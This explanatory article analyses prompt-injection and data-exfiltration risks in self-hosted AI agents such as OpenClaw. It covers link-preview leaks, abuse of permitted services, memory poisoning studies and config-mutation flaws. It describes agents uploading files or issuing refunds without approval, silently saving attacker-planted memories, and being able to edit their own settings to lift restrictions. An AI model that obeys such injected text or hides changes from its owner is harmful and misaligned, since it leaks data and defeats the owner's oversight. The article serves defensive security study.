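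A rule that the agent may write only to its owner would not have prevented this leak, because the agent did send its message to its owner. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes the same failure in a Slack connector that Anthropic published but no longer maintains. Slack's link previews could carry data outside the organisation even when the agent posted only in a private channel. The preview request comes from the chat service. When Rehberger tested a preview, his server recorded a visit from Slack's link-expanding program. A firewall on the owner's machine would therefore detect only a connection to the chat service, which the agent needs anyway.

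PromptArmor found OpenClaw exposed on its default Telegram settings and published a setting that turns link previews off, which stopped data from reaching PromptArmor's test site. Its report mentions no change to OpenClaw itself, and as of August 2026 OpenClaw's *Telegram* page still listed link previews as on by default. Owners can therefore prevent this leak themselves, but only if they know about it.

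The problem extends beyond Telegram and OpenClaw. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams among the affected platforms. In 2024, Rehberger warned about Slack in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* and showed that a program posting to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages. PromptArmor wants chat apps to offer such controls and agent developers to use them. Turning previews off by default would seem a minor inconvenience, since the owner loses only a thumbnail.

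### Shared storage

Saving a file to an ordinary local folder is private, but if the folder syncs to an online service and the owner has shared it, everyone with access gets a copy. Similarly, when an agent uploads changes to a code repository, everyone with access to the repository can read them. Microsoft lists writing to public GitHub repositories as a way to leak data. The attacker doesn't need their own server and can collect the data at any time.

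An agent can expose a whole file by leaking a download link to it. Willison describes a case from May 2026 involving Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks. It could send email to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Those emails could include external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can also create download links that work without a further login. An injection could put such a link into an image address, and the attacker could then download the whole file, despite the limit on how much text fits in an address.

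### When a permitted service accepts data from anyone

All these outputs can be restricted to a list of permitted destinations. This helps keep data from reaching an attacker's own server, but the list usually specifies services rather than individual accounts. If an attacker can get an account on a permitted service, the agent can still send data to them there.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork had this problem when it launched as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. It blocks connections from the virtual machine to most of the internet but allows them to Anthropic's own programming interface. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use this exception to steal files. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents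 and uploaded a file containing a hidden injection. Without asking the user for approval at any point, the agent then used the attacker's key to upload a loan document to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. The attacker could then open a chat and ask Claude about the document.

PromptArmor ran the demonstration on Claude Haiku, but the larger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records through the same route in another test. Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat service, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic was updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The list also never covered Cowork's web search and web fetch, which bypass the network controls completely, according to Cloud Security Alliance's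 *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*.

Owners of self-hosted agents could easily make the same mistake. An agent that uses a hosted model has to reach the model's provider, so almost any list of allowed addresses the owner wrote would include the provider's. An injected command can use that address too, unless the agent's commands and the runtime have separate rules.

Lists of permitted sites have failed in other ways. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can record an answer when someone merely loads an address, and PromptArmor used one to collect the contents of dozens of emails before Superhuman fixed the problem. Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public service for logging incoming requests in its default list. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration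 had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and added stricter control over links. Willison, who describes all three cases, had called limiting an agent to domains that can't leak data a "tricky proposition" in an earlier post about Claude's web-fetching tool. OpenAI adds that many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first address may not show where the request ends up.

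Permitted lists still help despite these failures, because each attacker had to find a service that was both on the list and able to pass data on, which is more work than setting up a server. But a short list of well-known companies isn't necessarily safe, because large companies run many services, most of which exist to accept data from the public.

### Damage without a leak

An attacker can also do harm without receiving any data. Microsoft calls these harms unintended actions, and they depend on which tools the agent has. An agent that can run commands may run the attacker's commands with the owner's permissions. An agent that can send email may send the owner's colleagues a link to a fake login page. That message would pass the usual checks for forged senders because it comes from the owner's account.

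The cryptocurrency and firewall goals in LivePI were of this kind. Brave has warned that if a browser agent is logged in to a bank, having it summarise a single Reddit post could let an attacker steal money. A payment needs an outside connection but doesn't have to contain private data, so a filter that searches outgoing text for such data would not catch it.

An agent with file tools can erase a folder even while offline, and on Telegram, OpenClaw gives it actions for deleting and editing messages. A recent backup can reverse much of this, but nothing can recall data that an outsider has already copied. PromptArmor found a smaller disruption in Claude. When it tried to read a file whose contents didn't match its type, the rest of that conversation returned errors. PromptArmor suggested that an injection could cause this deliberately, but did not demonstrate an attack.

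OpenClaw stores the Telegram preview setting in a configuration file in the owner's home folder. An agent with unrestricted file or shell access could presumably edit that file and turn previews back on after the owner had disabled them, reopening that route for private data to leak.

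## Why must inputs and outputs be counted together?

Permission to read and permission to send can each be acceptable alone but dangerous together, because an agent puts everything it reads into one context, where any of it can influence the next tool call. In most software, the program's code determines which inputs can affect which outputs, so it is reasonable to check permissions one at a time. An owner will probably review an agent's permissions the same way and approve each one, since reading email and fetching web pages look harmless and the agent needs some way to reply.

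OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. An attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The attack fails if either is missing, so an owner can remove whichever is less useful.

### Who can write and who can watch

A threat model sets out what an owner has to protect, who might attack it and what each attacker can do. A self-hosted agent's assets include private emails, files and stored passwords. They also include the accounts and money the agent can use on the owner's behalf, and the files and settings it can change. Teaching slides from UT Austin add time and budget. Irarrázaval (2026) gives a good reason to include them in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, which describes inviting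 strangers to email an OpenClaw agent and try to extract a file of secrets. None succeeded, but the experiment cost more than $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the agent's mail account, which took three days to restore.

Four kinds of attacker cover most of the ways a stranger's text can arrive:

| Attacker | Can write to | Can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | The mailbox, and comments on public pages | Emails the agent sends them, and anything it posts publicly |
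| Group member | Messages in the group, and their own display name | Everything the agent posts in the group |
| Compromised contact | Direct messages, email from a familiar address, and shared files | The agent's replies, and changes to shared files |
| Website author | Web pages, and files the agent downloads from them | Every address the agent requests from their server |

A compromised contact is someone the owner trusts whose account an attacker has taken over. Sender checks don't help because the message comes from an approved account. The attacker may also be able to learn about the owner's other conversations, because direct messages from all approved senders go into one shared session by default, according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. OpenClaw recommends separate sessions when several people can message the agent.

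An attacker can also send input through one channel and receive output through another. For example, an injected email can direct the agent to a website the attacker runs, so the attacker doesn't need a reply to the email. An owner therefore has to consider each source together with every output, including outputs on unrelated services.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the underlying problem and described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The incident involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to write optional debugging output,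 and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using. The code for writing debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the extra permission. Tymshare then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

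With an agent, the stranger supplies a sentence instead of a file name, and the agent acts on it with the owner's authority over the mailbox, files and accounts. The mail service sends the message because the login is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that in companies, too, a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised.

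Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes capabilities for AI agents as well. They should help when the owner's request is narrow. Checking the plumber's booking, for example, requires permission to read mail but not to send it. But if the owner asks the agent to deal with the whole inbox, the agent needs both permissions, and a stranger could misuse them through an email. Capabilities also suited Hardy's compiler better because it handled the user's file name and its own built-in file name in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach a different permission to each. A language model, by contrast, reads the owner's request and the stranger's email as one sequence.

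### The lethal trifecta

Hardy's account explains the mistake but doesn't identify which combinations of tools an owner should avoid. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a short test for vulnerability to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has "access to your private data" and "exposure to untrusted content", and can "externally communicate" in a way that would let an attacker steal the data. Untrusted content means any attacker-controlled text or image that could reach the model.

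A single connector can provide all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP connector, which could read public issues filed by anyone, read private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. Email alone can also be enough if the agent has permission to send, because the mailbox contains both strangers' messages and private ones, and the agent can send either to an outsider.

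Willison notes that vendors fixed most of the leaks reported in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which data left. They can't do this for people who assemble tools from different sources, and Willison advises such users to avoid the combination entirely. Most owners of self-hosted agents are in this position, but following the advice would mean giving up much of what they installed the agent to do.

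### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, is a broader rule that draws on the trifecta and a similarly named rule for Chromium. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it can (A) "process untrustworthy inputs", (B) "have access to sensitive systems or private data", or (C) "change state or communicate externally". If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

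Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, though an attacker could still send instructions from a friend's compromised account. The developer could remove B by running the assistant without sensitive data, perhaps in a test environment. The developer could restrict C by allowing new emails only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Each choice blocks the attack at a different point and limits the assistant's usefulness in a different way.

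Any agent with the trifecta has all three of Meta's properties, but the reverse isn't true. An agent that reads downloaded documents and can delete the owner's files, but can't send anything out, passes Willison's test because it can't leak data. It still has Meta's properties A, B and C, because deleting a file changes state. The Rule of Two also lets the developer keep all three properties if the agent is supervised, whereas the trifecta is only a warning.

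### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison welcomed the rule because it covered damage as well as theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every overlap between two properties as "safe". He argued that combining untrusted inputs with the ability to change things can cause harm even without private data, and that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply makes the rule consistent, but applying the rule now depends heavily on deciding what counts as sensitive. An owner who thinks B means only confidential data would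 wrongly exclude a folder of family photographs on a home computer, which might contain nothing secret but matter a great deal to the owner.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. The answer matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. If saving a note to memory doesn't count, an agent could read hostile text in a session that satisfies the rule and carry it into another session with different permissions.

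Meta also acknowledges that a user might approve a warning without reading it, and that an agent that follows the rule can still give a misleading answer. It expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. OpenClaw's half-hourly check is one such process, and on the single-owner defaults it has all three properties with no approval step. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while defences against injection remain unreliable, and it's hard to find a better short rule. But an owner who wants to know how much a particular change helps needs to look at the individual connections.

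### Sixteen paths through one agent

An example agent has access to private files and to four sources that outsiders can write to: a mailbox, web pages, a group chat and a shared folder. Its four outputs are outgoing email, web requests, chat messages and the same shared folder. The example excludes a shell tool because the agent could use one to recreate outputs that the owner has removed.

A path is one source paired with one output. A web page might cause the agent to send an email, or a group message might cause it to copy a private document into the shared folder. Because all four sources enter the same context, each can influence any of the four outputs, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 paths.

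If the owner removes outgoing email, four paths close, one from each source. Three outputs remain, so the number of paths falls to 4 × 3 = 12. Next, the owner limits web requests to a fixed list of destinations. At best this closes the web output and leaves 4 × 2 = 8 paths. But if a permitted site accepts data from anyone, as several did in the cases described earlier, the attacker can still use it and the number stays at 12.

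The owner then moves the group chat to a second agent. Group members can still manipulate this agent, but it has no access to private files, so it can't leak them. The main agent now has three sources and two outputs, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 paths. The split works only if the two agents are isolated from each other. According to OpenClaw, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can by default read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. If the owner moves the group chat without changing those settings, the old paths could stay open through the second agent.

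Counting inputs and outputs separately would hide most of the effect that removing a connection has on the number of possible leak paths. Removing email leaves the original agent with seven of its eight connections, which looks like a small improvement, but it cuts the paths from 16 to 12. If the owner removed all four outputs, a separate count would still include four inputs, although no path for a leak remained. Multiplying inputs by outputs also shows why separation can help without giving up any connections. If the owner divided the original inputs and outputs equally between two isolated agents, each would have 2 × 2 = 4 paths, for a total of eight instead of 16.

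### Why the number of paths does not measure risk

The number of paths depends partly on how someone groups the connections, so an agent with six paths isn't necessarily half as risky as one with 12. Listing web search, page fetching and the browser as separate inputs would add paths without changing the agent.

Some paths are also much easier to use than others. In LivePI, group chat attacks succeeded every time, while email attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in only 2% of cases. Moving the group chat closes two paths in the example, but it might do more good than removing outgoing email, which closes four. Attackers don't choose paths at random, so if an easy one stays open, closing several difficult ones may hardly reduce the chance of a successful attack.

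Researchers studying conventional software faced the same difficulty. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) define the attack surface through entry points, where data comes in, and exit points, where it goes out. They include indirect routes, such as a file that an attacker writes and the system later reads. They weight each route by the damage an attacker could do with it relative to the effort required, so a method running with full administrator rights counts for more than one running with ordinary rights.

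Manadhata and Wing use their measurements only to compare similar systems, and they warn that a large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities. Their metric adds up the contributions of individual methods, channels and data items. Adding them up suits software whose code limits where each input can go, but for an agent the sum would leave out the effect of the shared context.

Attacks can also fail repeatedly even when the path is open. Irarrázaval's agent could read the secrets, receive email from anyone and reply, yet more than 6,000 messages from over 2,000 people failed to extract anything. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of rules against following instructions in email. The result is encouraging for that configuration, but the inbox was unusual. After about 500 emails, the agent noted in its memory that the messages looked like a coordinated security exercise. Obvious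 attacks also made it more suspicious of later emails in the same batch, so Irarrázaval had it process each email in a fresh context.

The count is most useful for finding paths the owner overlooked and checking whether a proposed change would close them. It covers only leaks of private data. Deleted files and unwanted payments need separate lists, because the harmful act itself is the sink and no outsider has to receive any data.

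### OpenClaw's stated trust model

OpenClaw's security documentation puts identity first (who can talk to the agent), then scope (where the agent can act and with which tools). The language model's judgement comes last, on the assumption that someone can manipulate it. The project argues that most failures happen because someone messages the agent and it does what they ask, rather than through exotic exploits.

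In May 2026, OpenClaw's guidance still assumed one trusted operator per gateway; OpenClaw added an allowance for teams later. People who don't trust one another should run separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

In February 2026, OpenClaw's security policy listed prompt injection attacks as out of scope without qualification. The exclusion is now narrower, and the maintainers accept a report if the injected text got the agent past a restriction, because the restriction itself is then broken.

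OpenClaw's maintainers have applied that distinction in practice. OSV lists a flaw in a guard meant to stop the model from changing settings reserved for the owner. The guard missed several of these settings, including sandbox policy and gateway authentication, so a prompt-injected model with access to the owner-only configuration tool could have changed them permanently. The flaw was rated medium severity and fixed in version 2026.4.20. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a related failure in which the maintainers kept the list of protected settings by hand, and the program had gained settings that weren't on it. Applying the distinction did identify real bugs, but the boundary it relied on was incomplete.

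### The critics' case

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, consider agents of this kind insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, installable extensions and privileged access in one loop. Each might be manageable alone, but together they let a hidden instruction in a document lead to a real action. Li and colleagues treat OpenClaw as an example of a wider class and offer a design framework, but do not test it experimentally. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, describes a case in which one indirect injection induced OpenClaw to use a tool without approval.

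Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* goes further, describing agents with access to the whole file system, credentials and the network and "no privilege boundaries or approval gates". This is too strong as a description of the software, because OpenClaw has sender allowlists, tool policies, command approvals and an optional sandbox, but it fits the single-owner defaults much better. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest in raising alarm, though readers can easily check the default settings.

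OpenClaw's own early analysis supports much of the criticism. In a draft threat model dated 4 February, OpenClaw (2026) rated the remaining risk from direct injection as critical, because the program could detect suspicious patterns but did not block them. It rated indirect injection as high, because the model might ignore the warnings around external content. In one of the draft's attack chains, the agent reads a poisoned web page and private data then leaves the machine. The draft recommended turning the sandbox on by default, but OpenClaw still describes sandboxing as opt-in.

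### Testing both views

LivePI gives some support to putting identity first, because restricting who could make requests would have stopped the group chat attacks whichever model the owner used. But every model also failed in some cases where the owner made the request and the hostile text came from elsewhere. Checking who sent the request can't catch those attacks, because the owner sent it.

The documentation is also less consistent about where the model ranks than the order suggests. The page on prompt injection calls the choice of model the owner's "first and cheapest layer" and puts hard limits after it. Choosing a stronger model is easy, and LivePI suggests that it helps. But hostile text can still act on the model directly, so an owner shouldn't treat a stronger model as a replacement for the other layers.

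The vulnerability rule helps maintainers decide which reports they can act on, but it is a poor measure of an installation's safety. On the default settings, an injected email that gets the agent to run a shell command crosses no boundary, because the owner never set one. If the owner had set up a sandbox and the command escaped from it, the project would count the same attack as a vulnerability. The project therefore counts fewer successful attacks as flaws in its software when an owner uses fewer restrictions.

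Mixing trusted and untrusted text does create the danger, as critics say, but separating them completely would rule out much of the work people install an agent for. The criticism is more practical when applied to the default settings, which give one context so much access before the owner has decided which tasks need it.

The February policy also excluded reports that required write access to "trusted local state", including the agent's memory files. A stranger normally has no such access, but the agent can write to those files while a stranger's text is in its context.

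## What changes when injected text is saved to files or memory?

When an agent writes to a file that it will later read, the file is an output of one session and an input to a later one. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the inbox on Monday, and a stranger's email leads the agent to save a note giving the stranger's address as the accountant's. A control on outgoing data doesn't catch this because nothing leaves the machine. On Friday, the owner asks the agent to send this year's receipts to the accountant. The email is no longer in the agent's context, but the false address is in its notes, so it sends the receipts to the stranger.

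Each session might pass a check on its own, because the agent read a stranger's text but sent nothing in the first, and sent private files but read nothing from outside in the second. Whether Meta's Rule of Two catches the attack depends on whether saving a note counts as changing state, a question the mbgsec commentary raised. Deleting the email on Tuesday wouldn't help, because the note is a separate copy. An owner who investigated the Friday session would find no hostile message, only a line in a file the agent normally relies on.

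### What persists, and when it takes effect

Persistent state is the set of files that the agent reloads in later sessions. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and *Memory overview* describe most of the files in this table.

| Kind of state | Contents | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and persona | Operating rules, tone and boundaries | At the start of every session |
| Owner profile and long-term memory | Preferences, contacts, lasting facts and decisions | At the start of a session, unless OpenClaw has recorded the file as untrusted |
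| Daily notes | Observations and summaries, one file per day | When the agent searches for them; the latest two days also load after a manual reset |
| Skills | Written instructions and scripts | When the agent uses the skill |
| Configuration | The gateway's settings for tools, network access and permissions | Whenever the gateway applies them |

A false line in long-term memory reaches the model no matter what the owner asks about, while one in an old daily note has no effect until a search finds it. Scripts and settings can do harm even if the model never reads them.

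OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the template for an agent's operating rules, tells the agent that it starts each session fresh and that its saved files are its "continuity". If one of those files contains a false note, the agent therefore has no other memory to check it against.

### How the source gets lost

When the model summarises an email in a note, the note lacks OpenClaw's external-content markers unless software carries that information over. A later session may then load the note alongside things the owner really said. Even a failed attack can leave such a note. Walsh reported in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (August 2026) that OpenClaw saved text from emails the model had flagged as suspicious, but did not save the warning.

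*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss "source laundering". The paper contrasts it with an ordinary web search, where the agent will probably give the owner a reference to check. If the agent reads the same page during a background check and saves a claim from it, the agent may later present that claim as its own knowledge.

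### "Your Agent, Their Asset"

In an April 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested what poisoned files can make an agent do. They divided persistent state into knowledge (long-term memory), identity (the persona, owner profile and operating rules) and capability (skills). These categories don't include the gateway's own settings.

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail and to Stripe in test mode. They designed 12 harmful outcomes. Six involved leaking private data, such as a passport scan or customer records, and six involved actions that were hard to reverse, such as cancelling subscriptions or deleting emails. Each attack had two phases, almost always in separate sessions. The first planted something in the agent's files, and the second made a request that would trigger the harm. In one case, the agent saved a record of a refund routine that had never existed. When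 a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking.

An attack succeeded only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, so even a clarifying question counted as a defence. Each model was tested on 88 cases, including 12 with nothing planted. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
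|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Across the four models, planting text or code raised the average from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on the type of file. Half of the knowledge cases planted false context in the current conversation instead of a file, and these worked less well. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 80% of cases when the false fact was in its memory file, compared with 40% when it was only in the conversation. The other models showed smaller gaps. Saving injected text therefore seems to increase its effect as well as preserve it, since models appear to give more weight to their memory file than to what they have just read.

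The capability results combine two kinds of attack. When the harmful instruction was in a skill's written description, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3% on Opus 4.6. When the harmful code was in the skill's script, Opus 4.6 ran it every time. A model can refuse an instruction it reads, but OpenClaw doesn't require the model to read a script before running it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused to run some of them, which lowered the attack's success rate to 77.1%.

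These figures measure how dangerous a poisoned file is more than how easily a stranger could create one. The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, the channel the owner uses to talk to the agent, and in the capability cases they assumed the owner had installed the skill. The later request also had to match what they had planted. A real attacker would need another way to reach the agent, and would then have to wait for the owner to make a matching request.

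### False claims picked up in the background

Injected text can enter through the heartbeat, which runs inside the owner's main conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested this route on the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. They built a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, and posted false claims there. Some posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, some promoted unsafe financial products, and others cited academic papers that don't exist.

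The posts made false claims but gave the agent no instructions, so this was misinformation, not prompt injection in the strict sense, and a filter that looks for commands would miss them. When the owner raised the topic later in the same conversation, the claims misled agents with the most susceptible persona in 61% of cases and agents told to be sceptical in 17%. Unanimous agreement in the comments mattered more than whether a moderator had written the post. This helps attackers, because creating several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator.

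The researchers then tested whether the claims would reach long-term memory and affect a new session. When the owner didn't ask the agent to save anything, it saved none of the false claims. It saved them in 26.7% of cases after a casual hint, and in 91.1% when the owner asked it to review the session and update the memory file. In a new session, the saved claims misled the agent in 17.8% of all cases after the hint and 75.6% after the explicit request. Access to web search reduced the 75.6% figure to 42.2%.

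The attack was much weaker when the agent browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false. Even with the most explicit request, the agent saved the claim in 28.9% of cases and was misled later in 17.8%. The 17.8% appears to represent eight of 45 cases, from five personas and nine scenarios. That is enough to show that a false claim in a busy feed can still mislead the agent later, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

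The zero result without a save request is only partly reassuring. Before OpenClaw condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent step by default that reminds the agent to save anything important. Injected text could therefore be saved to memory even if the owner never asks the agent to remember anything.

### A memory planted by one email

In July 2026 the same group published *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues), which tests a more direct attack by a stranger. The attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback from the agent. The researchers trained a language model against a simulated agent to write these emails, then delivered each one through a working mail server among harmless messages.

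An attack succeeded if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of this in its visible reply, and let the memory affect its answer to a question in a later session. Of the 108 cases, 52 were used for training and 56 for testing. In the test cases, the attack succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 87.5% of the time when the agent checked mail in the background and 75% when the user asked it to. Against an agent built on Anthropic's software kit with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%, respectively. Five simpler attacks with fixed wording never succeeded against either agent, so a test that used only those would have made both look safe.

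The emails also worked on programs outside the training setup. With GPT-5.4 in the background, NanoClaw failed in 80.4% of cases and Hermes Agent in 82.1%. NanoClaw's containers can't do much to prevent this, because the agent is supposed to write to its own memory. Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with a separate database gave a similar failure rate, 85.7%.

Three existing defences gave little protection. A detector that inspects incoming text missed about 92% of the hostile emails. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved the false memory in 49% of cases. A monitor that reviews everything the agent did missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw, but only 40% of those on the agent built with Anthropic's kit.

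The 87.5% figure covers only false memories already known to work on GPT-5.4. The researchers started with 200 and kept the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour on that model when put directly into its files. The test also began with the email already in the inbox, so it didn't include spam filters. However, the researchers had not selected the memories by whether the agent would save them, and GPT-5.4 did save them in more than 94% of cases in both modes.

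Visible replies made a large difference to whether attacks succeeded. MiniMax-M2.5 saved almost every false memory when the user asked it to check mail, but its long replies usually revealed the attack, so only 21.4% of attacks met all three conditions. When the user also asked each agent to report what it had checked and done, OpenClaw's overall failure rate fell from 75% to 1.8%. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of these cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%, so this simple and apparently effective precaution helps only if the owner reads the report and removes the false memory. A background check may produce no reply to read.

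### When the agent can change its own settings

Configuration also persists between sessions, so a changed setting can remove a restriction for every later one. MITRE lists changing an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations, alongside prompt injection and tool misuse.

OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for changing the gateway's settings, but only when it is working for the owner. The agent may still read a stranger's text then, such as an email it opens while carrying out the owner's request. The guard meant to keep the model away from sensitive settings relied on a denylist, which blocked the settings it listed and permitted all others.

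After the guard's first failure, the maintainers added more settings to its list of protected settings, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026). The second advisory, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, shows that the longer list still had gaps. According to OSV, a model influenced by an attacker could change how OpenClaw ran commands, its network and encryption settings, where it forwarded credentials, and the controls on its own policies. The changes could survive a restart. The advisory rates the flaw high severity.

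Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent can now use the tool to change only a few prompt and model settings, and whether a group message has to mention it. The switch was meant to limit the harm when a developer adds a setting and forgets to update the list. With a denylist, the agent can change the new setting, and people may not notice until someone attacks it. The same mistake with an allowlist means, at worst, that the owner has to change the setting by hand.

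The permitted settings still have some effect on security. Turning off the mention requirement could let more group messages trigger the agent, although the group's allowlist would still apply. The fix also covers only this tool, so it wouldn't stop an agent with unrestricted shell access from editing the configuration file.

### Protecting the files

Wang and colleagues tried several defences, all of them text given to the agent. On Sonnet 4.5, adding safety facts to the memory file reduced the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 35.8%. Adding rules to the operating instructions reduced that of identity attacks from 85.4% to 49.2%. A skill containing a checklist to follow before any consequential action lowered these rates more, to 17.5% for knowledge attacks and 9.2% for identity attacks, but attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The checklist worked only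 if the agent loaded it at the start of each session. When the researchers installed it without this step, knowledge attacks still succeeded 71.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also told the agent to treat its memory and identity files as protected, proposing any lasting change and waiting for approval before writing it. Averaged over the four models, successful malicious writes fell from 87% to 5%. Legitimate updates fell from 100% to about 6%. They conclude that the models can't distinguish malicious writes from legitimate updates, and that protecting the files effectively stops the agent from learning.

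That second conclusion may be too strong. The instruction barred the agent from writing until the owner approved, so some of the blocked updates were presumably waiting for an answer. An owner who replied could still have an agent that learns, but would have to answer a question for every new preference or contact. The results show that the model isn't separating legitimate updates from injected ones, so the owner has to do it.

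Files also differ in how often they need to change. Operating rules rarely change, so making them read-only causes little inconvenience, and OpenClaw's current design makes only people responsible for editing them. Daily notes, however, need to be writable by the agent to be useful.

### Recording where a memory came from

OpenClaw has redesigned its memory since Zhang and colleagues tested the January version. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* argues that scanning text can't reliably catch false facts, so the program labels each memory, when saving it, as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. It stores the label in a database where the model can't change it by writing text.

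A background process called dreaming moves useful daily notes into long-term memory. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* once described it as off by default, but it is now on by default. Software excludes untrusted entries before the notes reach the model that merges them, however often the agent has looked those entries up. Heartbeat sessions can't supply entries for long-term memory either, which should close the route that the background study used. The agent can still search for untrusted notes, but they are marked as untrusted in the results.

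Labels have to follow information into whatever the agent writes, which is a form of taint tracking (explained in a later section). In an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a web page summary that the owner had requested received the owner's level of trust. OpenClaw now marks as untrusted everything the agent writes between reading a web page or search result and the next user message. This works only for tools that declare their results as coming from the network, so reading a local file, for example, doesn't trigger the marking. An agent that fetches mail through a command-line program, as OpenClaw did in the email study, may have the same gap.

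The reset at the next user message is also worth testing. If the agent reads a hostile page in the morning and the owner asks it in the evening to save what it learned, the request starts an unmarked turn even though the page may still be in the context. Requests of this kind produced the highest save rates in the background study. OpenClaw acknowledges that checking origins doesn't prevent every poisoning attack.

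These rules also restrict useful information, because much of what an agent should remember comes from other people. A plumber's new phone number counts as untrusted if it arrives in the plumber's email, so the agent has to search for it each time unless the owner asks it to remember the number. If OpenClaw records a whole memory file as untrusted, it leaves the file out of the automatic context, including any lines the owner wrote.

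### Asking the owner to review

OpenClaw summarizes each change to long-term memory in a separate file for the owner to read, and keeps the previous version. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a command that removes memories traced to a chosen session and stops the program from saving them again. The command covers entries that OpenClaw collected automatically from sessions, but it doesn't erase everything the agent has seen or written.

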